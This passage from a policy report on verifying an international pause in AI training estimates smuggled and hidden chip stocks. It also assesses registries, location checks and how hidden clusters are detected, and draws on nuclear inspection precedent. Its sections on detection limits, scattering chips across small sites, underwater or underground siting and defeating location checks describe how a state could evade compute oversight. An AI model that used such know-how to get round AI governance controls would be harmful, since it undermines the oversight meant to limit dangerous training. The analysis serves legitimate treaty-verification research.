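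They treat that million as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is shaky because a chip can have a known buyer but an unknown location. Epoch AI has traced only about 15 percent of the stock to specific buildings, though it looked only for large buildings. In the biggest smuggling cases so far, every chip had a named buyer in the sales records.

### Chips that left their declared owners

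The allegations against Megaspeed rest on a gap between the chips it imported and those found at its sites. According to Bloomberg's reporting, the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, while Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. Epoch AI lists the missing 50,000 in its smuggling database as about 111,000 H100-equivalents, because most appear to be newer models. Some may have been in storage or in transit, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none reached China.

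In the largest indictment, the Justice Department accuses several employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips to a front company, which passed most of them on to China through brokers. Epoch AI converts this to about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents. The indictment explicitly says $510 million worth reached China, in April and May 2025. It also says the front company could not have stored or used everything it bought. At about a kilowatt per chip, 80,000 chips need at least 80 megawatts, so comparing the buyer's orders with its electricity supply should have exposed the problem. The accusations have not been proven in court.

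These two cases make up almost 90% of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's database of alleged diversions from 2024 and 2025. In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI estimates the total by discounting for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that may not have arrived, then scaling up for undetected smuggling. Its median estimate is that a quarter of smuggling is detected, so it counts each confirmed chip as four. The resulting total is about 530,000 H100-equivalents, which implies that roughly 130,000 of the alleged ones reached China.

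The detection rate is close to a guess. Epoch AI drew on detection rates for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent), and gives a plausible range of 10 to 80 percent in its main text but 10 to 60 percent in a note. With the same 130,000 confirmed chips, a 10 percent rate would imply that 1.3 million were smuggled, and an 80 percent rate about 160,000.

Epoch AI's other method starts from the Chinese market, where selling these chips is legal and sellers advertise. It multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one handles in a year. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each moving between about 200 and 12,000 chips. For example, 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each would account for 120,000. Epoch AI then adds chips from buyers who arrange their own smuggling, which it estimates at about 18 percent of the total. The result for both years is 700,000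 H100-equivalents.

| Estimate of compute smuggled to China through 2025 | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, from alleged diversions | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from resale in China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| ChinaTalk | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |

The combined interval is narrower than either of the two original intervals, partly because Epoch AI averaged the simulated values. Averaging is reasonable if the two methods' errors are independent, but an inspector who doubts that they are should keep the wider intervals.

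The agreement between research groups is also less reassuring because their estimates share sources. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch AI took its seller counts from that work, and the newsletter ChinaTalk extended the 2024 estimate into 2025. Much of the underlying evidence is also thin. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s if the sellers described their stock truthfully. CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable, and several sellers may have been advertising the same chips.

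An inspector who relied on public records would miss nearly all smuggled chips. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, searched Chinese procurement notices and Asian customs data. It found that universities and research institutes had bought 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million over about six months. It also found 50 shipments, worth $13.4 million, that had passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. Those sums are tiny compared with the amounts in the Supermicro allegations, and C4ADS says its tally almost certainly understates the trade.

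Even a perfect count of smuggled chips would not give the number of hidden chips. Many smuggled chips went to ordinary companies that use them openly inside China, and Beijing could declare them when it joined a pause. But it could also leave them undeclared with little risk of being contradicted, since the seller's records place them in Malaysia or Taiwan. The estimates are best read as a measure of how many chips can go missing from supply-chain records while a capable government is trying to prevent it. At the end of 2025, that was about 3 percent of the world stock.

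### Chips that records missed at the factory

A balance that starts with finished chips can begin too late, because a company can acquire the dies inside them separately. Dies are the pieces of silicon that carry a processor's circuits, and an AI processor contains one or more of them, packaged with fast memory. The Institute for Progress report *The H20 Problem* says that Huawei obtained more than two million advanced dies from TSMC through shell companies, in violation of American export controls. When the report appeared in April 2025, the US government was considering a $1 billion fine for TSMC. A new rule requires chip factories to check more carefully who their customers are.

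Huawei's Ascend 910C combines two dies and reaches roughly 80 percent of an H100's 16-bit speed. Two million dies could become a million chips, or about 800,000 H100-equivalents, before losses in packaging. That exceeds Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggled chips, and its database of smuggling cases doesn't include any involving dies. Some of the dies have presumably gone into products that analysts already count as Huawei's output. The rest would appear in TSMC's books as sales to a customer other than Huawei.

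Dies are useless for AI training without memory, so inspectors should keep a separate balance for memory too. Only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make high-bandwidth memory on a large scale, but buyers can stockpile it before controls begin. IFP reports that word of planned American controls on this memory leaked almost six months before they took effect in December 2024, and that Huawei used the time to buy a year's supply. Negotiations over a pause would probably last longer than six months, which would give every government involved even more warning.

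The output of China's own factories is harder to establish. In 2025, American officials thought Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* makes a deliberately aggressive assumption of 800,000, which it describes as double the highest public estimate, so that estimate was about 400,000. If each chip is worth about one H100, the gap between 200,000 and 400,000 is 1 percent of the world stock, as large as the production error in the worked example. The same paper calculates that even 800,000 Huawei chips would have only about 5 percent of the computing power that Nvidia sold that year. Uncertainty about Huawei's output therefore hardly affects the world total, but it matters a great deal to anyone drawing up a balance for China.

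Entirely secret chip production is a smaller worry for now. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a covert factory for frontier AI chips infeasible because the plant would be too large and complex. False reporting by a known factory is more plausible, and the remedy is to put inspectors inside it.

### How much a state could keep back

The AI Futures Project estimates that, under its Plan A, China could secretly hold 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (80 percent interval) without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that China starts setting chips aside a year before the agreement and does so competently, and that the United States competently carries out its side of the plan.

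Other figures connected with the plan seem to contradict this one mostly because they measure different things. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, ten times the stock at the end of 2025. For that stock, the interval is 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The project's median for a covert effort is 1.5 million, or 0.75 percent of the stock, which does not account for the chance of detection. The covert project in the scenario has about 500,000, or 0.25 percent. Both figures are within the interval.

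If the planners could track 98.5 percent of chips, 1.5 percent would be untracked, which is close to the top of the project's interval, 1.4 percent of the world's compute. But Astral Codex Ten also makes the much stronger claim that at least 98.5 percent of China's chips would be under inspection. Chinese companies had about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and 1.5 percent of that is 17,000. The top of the interval would have been 280,000, almost a quarter of what those companies had. Inspectors should plan for 280,000, because the interval is a share of the world's compute.

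In a summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox say that about 99 percent of AI compute sits in large data centers that governments could declare. That figure describes where owners keep their chips when they have no reason to hide them, not how many chips a government could move out of those data centers in a year.

The Supermicro indictment allows a rough check. Prosecutors allege that $510 million worth of servers reached China in two months. A year at that pace would bring in about 170,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.9 percent of the stock at the end of 2025. So a single channel, run by a handful of people in violation of American law, might have covered more than half of Plan A's interval. A state could use several channels and add chips from its own factories. But Plan A's inspectors would have customer records and access that American export officials lacked.

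Epoch AI's low estimate of past smuggling is 290,000 chips, or 1.4 percent of the stock at the end of 2025, the same share as Plan A's upper figure. That figure holds only if tracing recovers most of the smuggled chips or China declares them. Either could happen, but with an ordinary inspectorate, 1.4 percent looks more like a central estimate than an upper limit. If all 660,000 chips in Epoch AI's median estimate stayed hidden, the hidden share would be 3.3 percent, and the break-even slowdown for permitted clusters would fall from about 70 to about 30.

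*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* supposes, as an illustration, that 5 percent of the compute of one developer or of China might be in secret data centers. For China at the end of 2025, that would be 58,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.3 percent of the world stock, which is well inside Plan A's interval. The figure would reach a million, the number that Koopmanschap and Barten could not account for, only if 5 percent of the whole world's compute were hidden.

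The same article says that intelligence agencies have historically counted covert assets such as tanks and warheads with a median error of 15 percent. That number is hard to judge because the article does not list the cases behind it. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, pointed out that American intelligence agencies do not systematically score their own estimates, so any such median depends on which cases somebody chose to collect. For China's 1.16 million H100-equivalents, a 15 percent error would be 174,000, and since 15 percent is the median, the error would be larger in half of the cases.

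There is also little reason to expect the errors to average out. According to a political scientist writing in Good Authority, intelligence agencies since the 1960s have underestimated other countries' nuclear progress ten times as often as they have overestimated it, with Iraq in 2003 as the famous exception. If chip counts also tend to be too low, inspectors should add a margin to their best estimate of the hidden stock.

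| Figure | What it measures | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1.4% | World compute that China could hide under Plan A | 20,000 to 280,000 at the end of 2025; 200,000 to 2.8 million in 2029 |
| 1.5% | Chips left untracked, as Astral Codex Ten applies it to China | 17,000 at the end of 2025 |
| 5% | Illustrative share of China's compute in secret sites | 58,000 at the end of 2025 |
| 15% | Median error of past intelligence counts, applied to China | 174,000 at the end of 2025 |
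| About 3% | World compute smuggled to China, median | 660,000 through 2025 |
| About 5% | World compute with no traceable owner | About 1 million |

Only the figures in the first row estimate what would stay hidden from inspectors after an agreement. The others are reasons to trust or doubt those estimates. On this evidence, a planner could reasonably use 1 percent as a working figure and also test every decision against 3 percent.

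### Registries and location checks

A chip registry lists every chip's serial number, owner and site. Seven of the eight verification proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include one. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system in which inspectors would record each new chip at the factory and follow it through testing, packaging and installation in a monitored data center. The inspectors would normally refuse any transfer outside the system. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also prefer tracking chips to tracking buildings. They think a state that had 5,000 chips could probably hide a cluster of that size.

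Tracking chips would create several chances to catch a cheat. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) identifies at least two ways to detect each method of getting chips to an undeclared site, and at least two more ways to detect their storage and use there. If four independent checks each had a 50% chance of working, a cheat would get past all of them one time in sixteen. But the checks may not be independent, because one bribed official or forged invoice could defeat several at once.

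Location checks would keep the registry up to date between inspections. A trusted server sends a registered chip a random number and times how long the chip takes to return it, signed with a secret key that only that chip holds. The signal travels both ways and can't exceed the speed of light, about 300 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometers of the server. An operator can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer without extracting the key or putting the key in another device near the server.

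The method can show that a chip registered in Malaysia has not gone to Beijing, if there is a server close by. It can't show that the chip has stayed in the right building, because a chip moved to a warehouse across town would reply in nearly the same time. A chip that stops answering may be broken, switched off or gone, and inspectors would have to go and check. But they would learn of a problem within days, whereas in the Supermicro case shipments allegedly went on until the front company had bought $2.5 billion worth of servers.

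Neither measure works as well on chips sold before the pause. A location check needs a chip with a protected key, software that responds to the check, and a record of which key belongs to which chip. The owner of an old chip may have to install that software, and an owner who is hiding the chip won't do it. A hidden cluster can also train without any outside connection. Inspectors notice when a registered chip stops responding because they expect an answer, but they don't expect one from a chip that was never registered.

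For the old stock, inspectors have to reconstruct the registry from sales invoices, shipping papers, repair requests and declarations. These records usually identify the first buyer and become less reliable with every resale. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States needs a know-your-customer scheme, in which sellers verify and record their customers' identities, even to enforce its existing controls. Such records would be more useful for a pause if sellers started keeping them years before it began.

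New registrations don't reduce the error on old chips. Suppose a complete registry of new chips began in January 2027, when manufacturers had sold 52 million H100-equivalents, and the stock grew to 200 million by 2029, as in Plan A. The registry would then cover about three-quarters of the world's compute. But a 1 percent error on the older 52 million would still leave 520,000 unaccounted for, enough for six simultaneous training runs the size of Grok 4's.

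Registering new chips stops the hidden stock from growing, and the chips already hidden will slowly wear out. If 5 percent failed each year and the owner could not replace them, a hidden stock of 280,000 would shrink to about 217,000 after five years.

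## Finding hidden sites and scattered chips

When the stock balance shows that chips are missing, inspectors have to look for them. Chips stored in a warehouse are almost impossible to find, but they can't train anything while they sit there. Chips in use draw electricity, turn nearly all of it into heat, and fail often enough that people have to repair them.

### How many megawatts to look for

The 81,000 H100s in the earlier example would draw about 57 megawatts at 700 watts each. Servers, networking and cooling need more power. Koopmanschap and Barten allow about 1 kilowatt per chip in total, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* allows about 1.3. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, allow about 1.5. The cluster would therefore need between 81 and 122 megawatts, and 105 is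 a reasonable middle figure.

A cheater who trained more slowly and used newer chips could get by with much less power. Spread over two years, the same run needs 20,000 H100s, or 26 megawatts. Newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one data center in Nebraska runs the equivalent of 199,000 H100s on 237 megawatts, or about 1.2 kilowatts each, not counting cooling. By late 2028, it projects the equivalent of 904,000 H100s on 395 megawatts, or 0.44 kilowatts each. At that efficiency, the two-year run would need less than 9 megawatts. The 160 H100s that could break the MIRI draft's limit in 180 days need about 0.2 megawatts.

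### Images, heat and electricity

A large data center is easy to recognize in a satellite image if each pixel covers 50 centimeters or less. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes a big hall with a flat, pale roof, an electrical substation, rows of backup generators, and cooling towers topped with large fans. The study concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, since smaller ones may be inside ordinary buildings. Warehouses can be mistaken for data centers, but they have loading bays where a data center has cooling equipment.

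According to the study, satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch and better for following construction at a known site. In the emirate of Ajman, images from May 2024 showed construction yards five months before the developer announced a 100-megawatt data center there, but the analyst already knew where to look. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, so photographing all of China once would cost at least $144 million. Governments have their own satellites, but a person or program still has to examine the images.

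Infrared images can help show whether a building is in use. SatVu, a company that sells them, says in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that rooftop chillers, substations and cooling plants give off heat that its satellites can detect. DataCentreNews UK reports a resolution of 3.5 meters by day and night, so each pixel covers about 12 square meters. A 10-megawatt data center with a floor area of 2,000 square meters would fill about 160 pixels and release five times as much heat per square meter as full sunlight delivers. A shipping container with 100 chips would fill two or three pixels. The satellite specifications come from the seller, not from a search for hidden clusters. Steelworks and cement plants also give off a lot of heat, so infrared is probably most useful for checking a data hall that its owner claims to have shut down.

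Electricity records can reveal a data center because its demand hardly changes between day and night. A utility would notice a 10-megawatt customer with this pattern, but it would have other customers like it. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above that size worldwide, which is probably an undercount. They also cite 137 American cryptocurrency mines with an average capacity of 75 megawatts, so a cluster of 81,000 H100s could pass for a large mine. Smelters, paper mills and chip factories draw steady power too. At 1 megawatt, similar customers include hospitals and cold-storage warehouses, and at 0.1 megawatts the United States alone has millions of them.

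A hostile state can withhold its utilities' records or generate the power separately from the grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, enough for the example cluster. Gas turbines are easier to see. In Memphis, xAI had permission for 15 turbines at its Colossus data center, and photographs from a chartered flight in 2025 showed 35.

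If a factory might be hiding a cluster, inspectors can compare its electricity use with its output. Making a ton of aluminum takes roughly 14 to 15 megawatt-hours. A smelter that diverted 105 megawatts to chips all year would produce over 60,000 tons less aluminum than its electricity use implies.

### Purchases, records and people

Records of cooling equipment orders can help reveal a large hidden site. An air-cooled chiller typically removes about a megawatt of heat, so the example cluster would need around a hundred of them, or a smaller number of large cooling towers. A cluster of 1,000 H100s might need only one or two chillers, so its order could look like a supermarket's.

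Networking equipment is more distinctive. Teague and colleagues describe a standard design in which 8,192 chips need 292 switches, the devices that pass data between servers. At the same ratio, 81,000 chips would need almost 2,900 switches, along with a very large number of optical cables. Few businesses other than data centers buy that much. Most false alarms would come from lawful data centers that are expanding, and inspectors could clear those by checking where the equipment went. Purchases would be harder to spot for clusters below about a thousand chips, which would need only a few dozen switches. This method also depends on suppliers keeping honest records, and a state with its own manufacturers could instruct them not to.

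Open sources work best where companies need permits and journalists can ask questions. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI finds sites through news, satellite images and its own earlier research, then studies permits and company disclosures. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* adds land-use maps and gas turbine permits to these sources. These methods have found many sites of tens of megawatts or more, whose owners mostly wanted customers, investors or permits. The owner of a secret cluster has none of those reasons to leave a public record. Announcements can also mislead. The Ajman developer, for example, reported finished steel structures months before they appeared in satellite images.

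Intelligence agencies can intercept messages, recruit informants and follow payments. Intercepting training traffic is unlikely to help, because traffic within a single cluster never leaves the building. Following payments is more promising. Rahman argues that hardware purchases in the hundreds of millions of dollars are easy to detect when a private company makes them in a market economy. But a state can pay from a secret budget, and a run of 10^24 FLOP needs only $8 million of hardware, which either a company or a state can hide among ordinary purchases.

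The chance of a whistleblower depends on how many people know what a site is for, not on its size in megawatts. A large cluster needs constant attention from staff. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3.1-405B on 16,384 H100s. At that rate, a cluster of 81,000 chips would have 38 interruptions a day. Some need only a restart, but others need a technician, who will notice what they are repairing.

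Rewards could encourage whistleblowers to come forward. The American securities regulator gives them 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties, and the Senate has passed a bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, that would apply the same model to chip smuggling. Rahman would extend it to unauthorized training. But rewards also attract mistaken and malicious tips, and a program run from Washington can do little to protect an employee of a foreign army. Rahman therefore rates the effectiveness of whistleblowing as high against private actors but "low" against states.

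A challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a suspected site, can show whether a tip is true. Rahman rates these inspections as moderately effective against both kinds of cheating. They work well on large clusters because the evidence is hard to move. The example cluster's roughly 10,000 servers weigh about 1,300 tons, but sixteen H100s fit in two servers, which a van could take away before the inspectors arrived.

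Inspectors can make only a limited number of visits. Under their last nuclear arms treaty, the United States and Russia allowed each other 18 inspections a year. About 3 percent of America's nearly six million commercial buildings have central chillers, so about 180,000 are candidates for a 1-megawatt cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten hope to narrow such lists by combining images with electricity records, and they treat the two sources as independent. The sources may be independent for a hidden cluster, but a hospital with large chillers also uses a lot of power around the clock, so both could flag it. Other kinds of evidence, such as a tip or a suspicious order for switches, would probably narrow the list more.

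### Where detection breaks down

In a July 2026 paper, Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that inspectors can find clusters down to roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them. They base this mainly on what cooling equipment a cluster needs and which other buildings have the same equipment. The last column of the table uses the earlier assumption of 16-bit training at 40 percent utilization.

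| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling | Where else it appears | Training in 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Rows of cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Mostly on much larger buildings | 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices | 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small air-conditioning units on a 12-meter container | Similar units on 43% of US commercial buildings | 6.2 × 10^23 FLOP |

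Large cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. A 10-megawatt cluster fits into a building of about 2,000 square meters. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have any cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. A row of large towers beside a small building is therefore a good reason to look more closely.

Koopmanschap and Barten support this reasoning with one test of a program by Joshua Clymer for recognizing data centers in satellite images. The program recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in the sample but missed the four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

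Four misses are weak evidence for a precise limit. If the program could find half of all small data centers, it would still miss four in a row about 6 percent of the time. The largest one it missed had only 3.2 megawatts, so the limit could be well below 10 megawatts. But recognizing data centers in a prepared sample is much easier than searching a country, where even a tiny rate of false alarms would produce thousands of buildings to check. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single study and that intelligence agencies may do better. The 10-megawatt figure is best treated as a rough guide to the size below which a data center's cooling equipment stops standing out.

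Inspectors should also think of the limit as 10 megawatts rather than 10,000 chips, because the equipment that reveals a site depends on how much heat the site produces. At the efficiency Epoch AI projects for the Omaha site, 10 megawatts would run about 23,000 H100-equivalents.

A cheat with even 10,000 H100s could, in 180 days, complete 62 times the computation that the MIRI draft allows, which is close to the 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP that Rahman lists for OpenAI's GPT-5. Better algorithms would also let the same number of chips train more capable models. At the rates of improvement considered earlier, after roughly two to five years of a pause, a 180-day run for a model as capable as Grok 4 would need fewer than 10,000 H100s. For this reason, Scher (2026) argues in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that a durable halt has to restrict algorithms and data as well as computing.

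All of this assumes that the owner doesn't try to hide the site. If the owner does, Koopmanschap and Barten say that inspectors cannot rule out even a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents with full confidence, though hiding one would be difficult. The figure reflects how little research exists on concealment and on how well intelligence agencies could detect it. It is not calculated, so it doesn't give the probability that a site that large would escape notice.

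Teague and colleagues examine hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. Satellites would probably not detect the heat from a working cluster except in calm, shallow water, and underwater microphones would do only slightly better. But building the cluster would be conspicuous. Laying the power cable alone would require one of perhaps 20 to 30 suitable ships, which carry tracking transponders. Microsoft's best-known underwater capsule used 240 kilowatts, so the 81,000-chip cluster would need more than 400 of them. Nobody could reach a sealed capsule to replace a failed connection, and the Meta run was interrupted about every three hours.

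Teague and colleagues therefore consider underground sites and disguised industrial buildings more likely. Excavation can show up in images, although a tunnel for chips may look like any other tunnel. Sensors that pick up vibrations from pumps and fans can help confirm a suspicion, but someone has to place them near the site, and good damping could hide the vibrations.

### One large site or many small ones

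A cheat can avoid the physical searches by splitting the chips among small sites, though this makes training less efficient, as described earlier. A set of 16 H100s uses about 21 kilowatts, roughly as much as 17 American homes, and needs no special cooling. Rahman calculates that each site would need less than 40 megabits a second of internet traffic, which is below the average American speeds for both downloads (310) and uploads (57). Encryption hides what the traffic contains. Rahman rates internet monitoring as having very low effectiveness against any cheat.

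Splitting the chips also creates more leases, deliveries and repair visits. MIRI argues that these would expose the network, and that a frontier-scale operation would be "highly unlikely" to stay secret. It would need tens of thousands of sites, technicians would have to set up and maintain each one, and nobody could guarantee that every technician would keep quiet. Inspecting one site might also reveal links to the others.

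The argument depends heavily on the number of sites. Suppose each site has an independent chance *p* of revealing the network during the run. As with random checks, the chance that at least one of *N* sites does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Nobody knows *p*, so the table uses two possible values with the site counts from Rahman's simulations.

| Run | Sites | Exposure if *p* = 0.1% | Exposure if *p* = 1% |
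|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | 0.2% | 2% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | 3% | 29% |
| 10^25 FLOP, with fivefold sites under the memory limit | 170 | 16% | 82% |
| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP (Llama 3.1-405B) | 625 | 46% | 99.8% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | 99% | Almost certain |

MIRI's conclusion is convincing for runs of 10^26 FLOP and above. But someone who secretly trains at only ten times the draft's limit needs a few dozen sites and could easily avoid detection. The argument is unconvincing for runs of 10^24 FLOP.

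The calculation may also exaggerate how quickly risk grows with the number of sites. Each new site adds landlords and neighbors, but it doesn't necessarily require more technicians. At Meta's rate, the network of 4,706 sites would have about 36 interruptions a day, which a few dozen people could probably handle even if each one required a visit. An army could choose those people carefully, and they might not know what the machines are doing. It could also put the sites on its own bases, where there are no landlords.

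Finding one site does not necessarily expose the network. Under the MIRI draft, owning 16 H100s without declaring them is legal, and MIRI admits that an owner could deny any connection to a banned run. If 1 percent of the 20 million chips sold by the end of 2025 were in such sets, there would be 12,500 lawful sites, and a network of 34 would add less than 0.3 percent. Inspectors would need evidence from the machines themselves, such as matching copies of a model. They should also visit suspected sites at the same time, because training with newer methods can continue after some sites are lost.

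Several medium-sized sites may be harder to find than either one large site or thousands of tiny ones. Eleven sites of just under 10 megawatts could hold the whole example cluster. Each would be near or below the size at which cooling equipment stands out, and if each had a 1 percent risk of being found, the chance of at least one being found would be only about 10 percent. The sites would still need to exchange data, but Rahman finds that the penalty for scattering rises much less steeply when sites can be larger.

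*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training continues to scale, inspectors could lose the ability to physically detect frontier runs within a decade. Inspectors have never had that ability for runs near the MIRI draft's limit.

### A yearly chance of discovery

In a declared cluster, inspectors can choose jobs at random from a complete list and calculate how likely they are to catch a false one, but there is no complete list of hidden sites. Inspectors could list buildings instead. If one site is hidden among the 180,000 American buildings with central chillers, 18 random visits have a 0.01 percent chance of finding it, and a 95 percent chance would take 171,000 visits. The site might also be in a tunnel or on a military base that isn't on the list, so a year of clean inspections would provide almost no evidence about whether it exists.

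It makes more sense to estimate how likely a hidden project is to come to light in a year by any route, including a defector, an odd purchase or a satellite image. If that chance is *r* and stays the same each year, the chance of discovery within *t* years is

1 − (1 − *r*)^*t*

If *r* were 20 percent, for example, inspectors would catch a six-month run about 11 percent of the time and a three-year program about 49 percent of the time.

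| Time in operation | *r* = 10% | *r* = 20% | *r* = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5% | 11% | 23% |
| 2 years | 19% | 36% | 64% |
| 3 years | 27% | 49% | 78% |
| 5 years | 41% | 67% | 92% |

There is no record of hidden AI clusters from which to estimate *r*. *Additional research for Plan A* reports "substantial uncertainty" about its model of covert projects. A coalition could estimate *r* better by having one team set up harmless test sites and timing how long another team takes to find them.

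Estimates of the chance of discovery should count the time from when the cheat starts buying and building. The Federation of American Scientists says that most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. If the chance of discovery is 20 percent a year, including two years of preparation before a six-month training run raises the total chance from 11 to 43 percent. If the cheat finished building before the pause, fewer people were looking during construction, but inspectors can still check old satellite images and sales records.

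A cheater also has to choose between a large, short run and a small, long one. The example run could use 81,000 H100s for 180 days or 20,000 for two years. If both sites had a 20 percent yearly risk of discovery, the longer run would be more than three times as likely to be discovered (36 percent against 11). With the larger site's risk at 20 percent, the longer run is safer only if the smaller site's yearly risk is below about 5 percent. That is plausible if the main risk is detection by satellite and the site uses less than 10 megawatts, but less so if the main risk is an employee reporting it.

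## Which route states took under nuclear inspection

The closest precedent for covert AI training is the record of states hiding nuclear work from inspectors. A state that wants a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which it can take from a declared plant or make in a secret one. Iraq, North Korea and Iran all worked in secret at first. Iraq turned to declared material when it needed material quickly, and Iran later produced its largest stock in plants that inspectors were visiting.

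Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections, called safeguards, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA lists three things that inspectors in such a state must detect: the removal of declared material ("diversion"), undeclared production in declared plants ("misuse"), and undeclared material or activities anywhere else. Secret training on a permitted cluster is closer to misuse than to diversion, because the chips stay where they are.

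### Material accounting and timely detection

Inspectors check declared nuclear material with a balance much like the one for chips:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Inspectors can count the fuel assemblies at a reactor, so the count should match the records exactly. At a reprocessing plant, which dissolves used fuel to extract plutonium, they have to measure liquids and powders, and small errors add up. If a plant separates eight metric tons of plutonium a year and the total measurement error is 1 percent, the year's total is uncertain by 80 kilograms. Inspectors therefore also rely on cameras and seals.

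The IAEA judges how large a loss matters by the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (HEU). HEU is uranium that contains at least 20 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The 80-kilogram error above equals ten significant quantities of plutonium. These thresholds may be too high. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an earlier argument that the values for plutonium and HEU should be about one-eighth as large.

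Inspectors also need to notice a loss before the state can turn the material into a weapon. The IAEA estimates that this takes 7 to 10 days for plutonium or HEU metal, 1 to 3 weeks for their pure compounds, and 1 to 3 months for material still in used reactor fuel. Low-enriched uranium takes 3 to 12 months, because the state must enrich it first. These estimates assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. Inspectors have to visit more often when the time is shorter. Frequent visits can catch a state that takes a significant quantity all at once, and the yearly balance can reveal many small thefts.

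### Iraq before 1991

Iraq had declared two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) reports that inspectors visited these areas twice a year and that the areas covered little more than a quarter of the site.

After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq started a secret program to enrich uranium. Albright (2002), in *Iraq’s Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, counts at least five enrichment methods and puts the cost at more than $1 billion. The main method used huge electromagnets to separate uranium isotopes, as the United States had done during the Second World War. Iraq chose it partly because export controls did not cover the main equipment.

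The program became known only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors special powers to search the country. The first team arrived in May and found no proof of enrichment, but at Tarmiya, which Iraq said was a transformer factory, it noticed an electricity supply far too large for one. Reconnaissance photographs then showed that, as soon as the team had left, Iraqis dug up large discs near Tuwaitha that turned out to be magnets.

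A second team went to look for the equipment and arrived unannounced at a military camp. While guards held the team at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by another exit. Their colleagues chased it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles carrying the equipment. On July 7 Iraq declared the enrichment program and nearly 400 metric tons of uranium that it had never reported.

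Iraq had also separated a few grams of plutonium at Tuwaitha from material irradiated in a reactor under safeguards, according to FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*. The amount was trivial, but a state that puts undeclared uranium into an inspected reactor can make plutonium without anything going missing from its declared stock.

When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, its secret plants had produced virtually no highly enriched uranium, so its leaders ordered a crash program to take the fuel that inspectors were watching. FAS's *Iraqi Nuclear Weapons* lists fresh fuel containing 12.6 kilograms of uranium-235, about half a significant quantity, and irradiated fuel containing another 35.6 kilograms. Engineers were to extract the uranium, enrich some of it further in 50 centrifuges (spinning machines that separate isotopes) built for the purpose, and turn it into metal.

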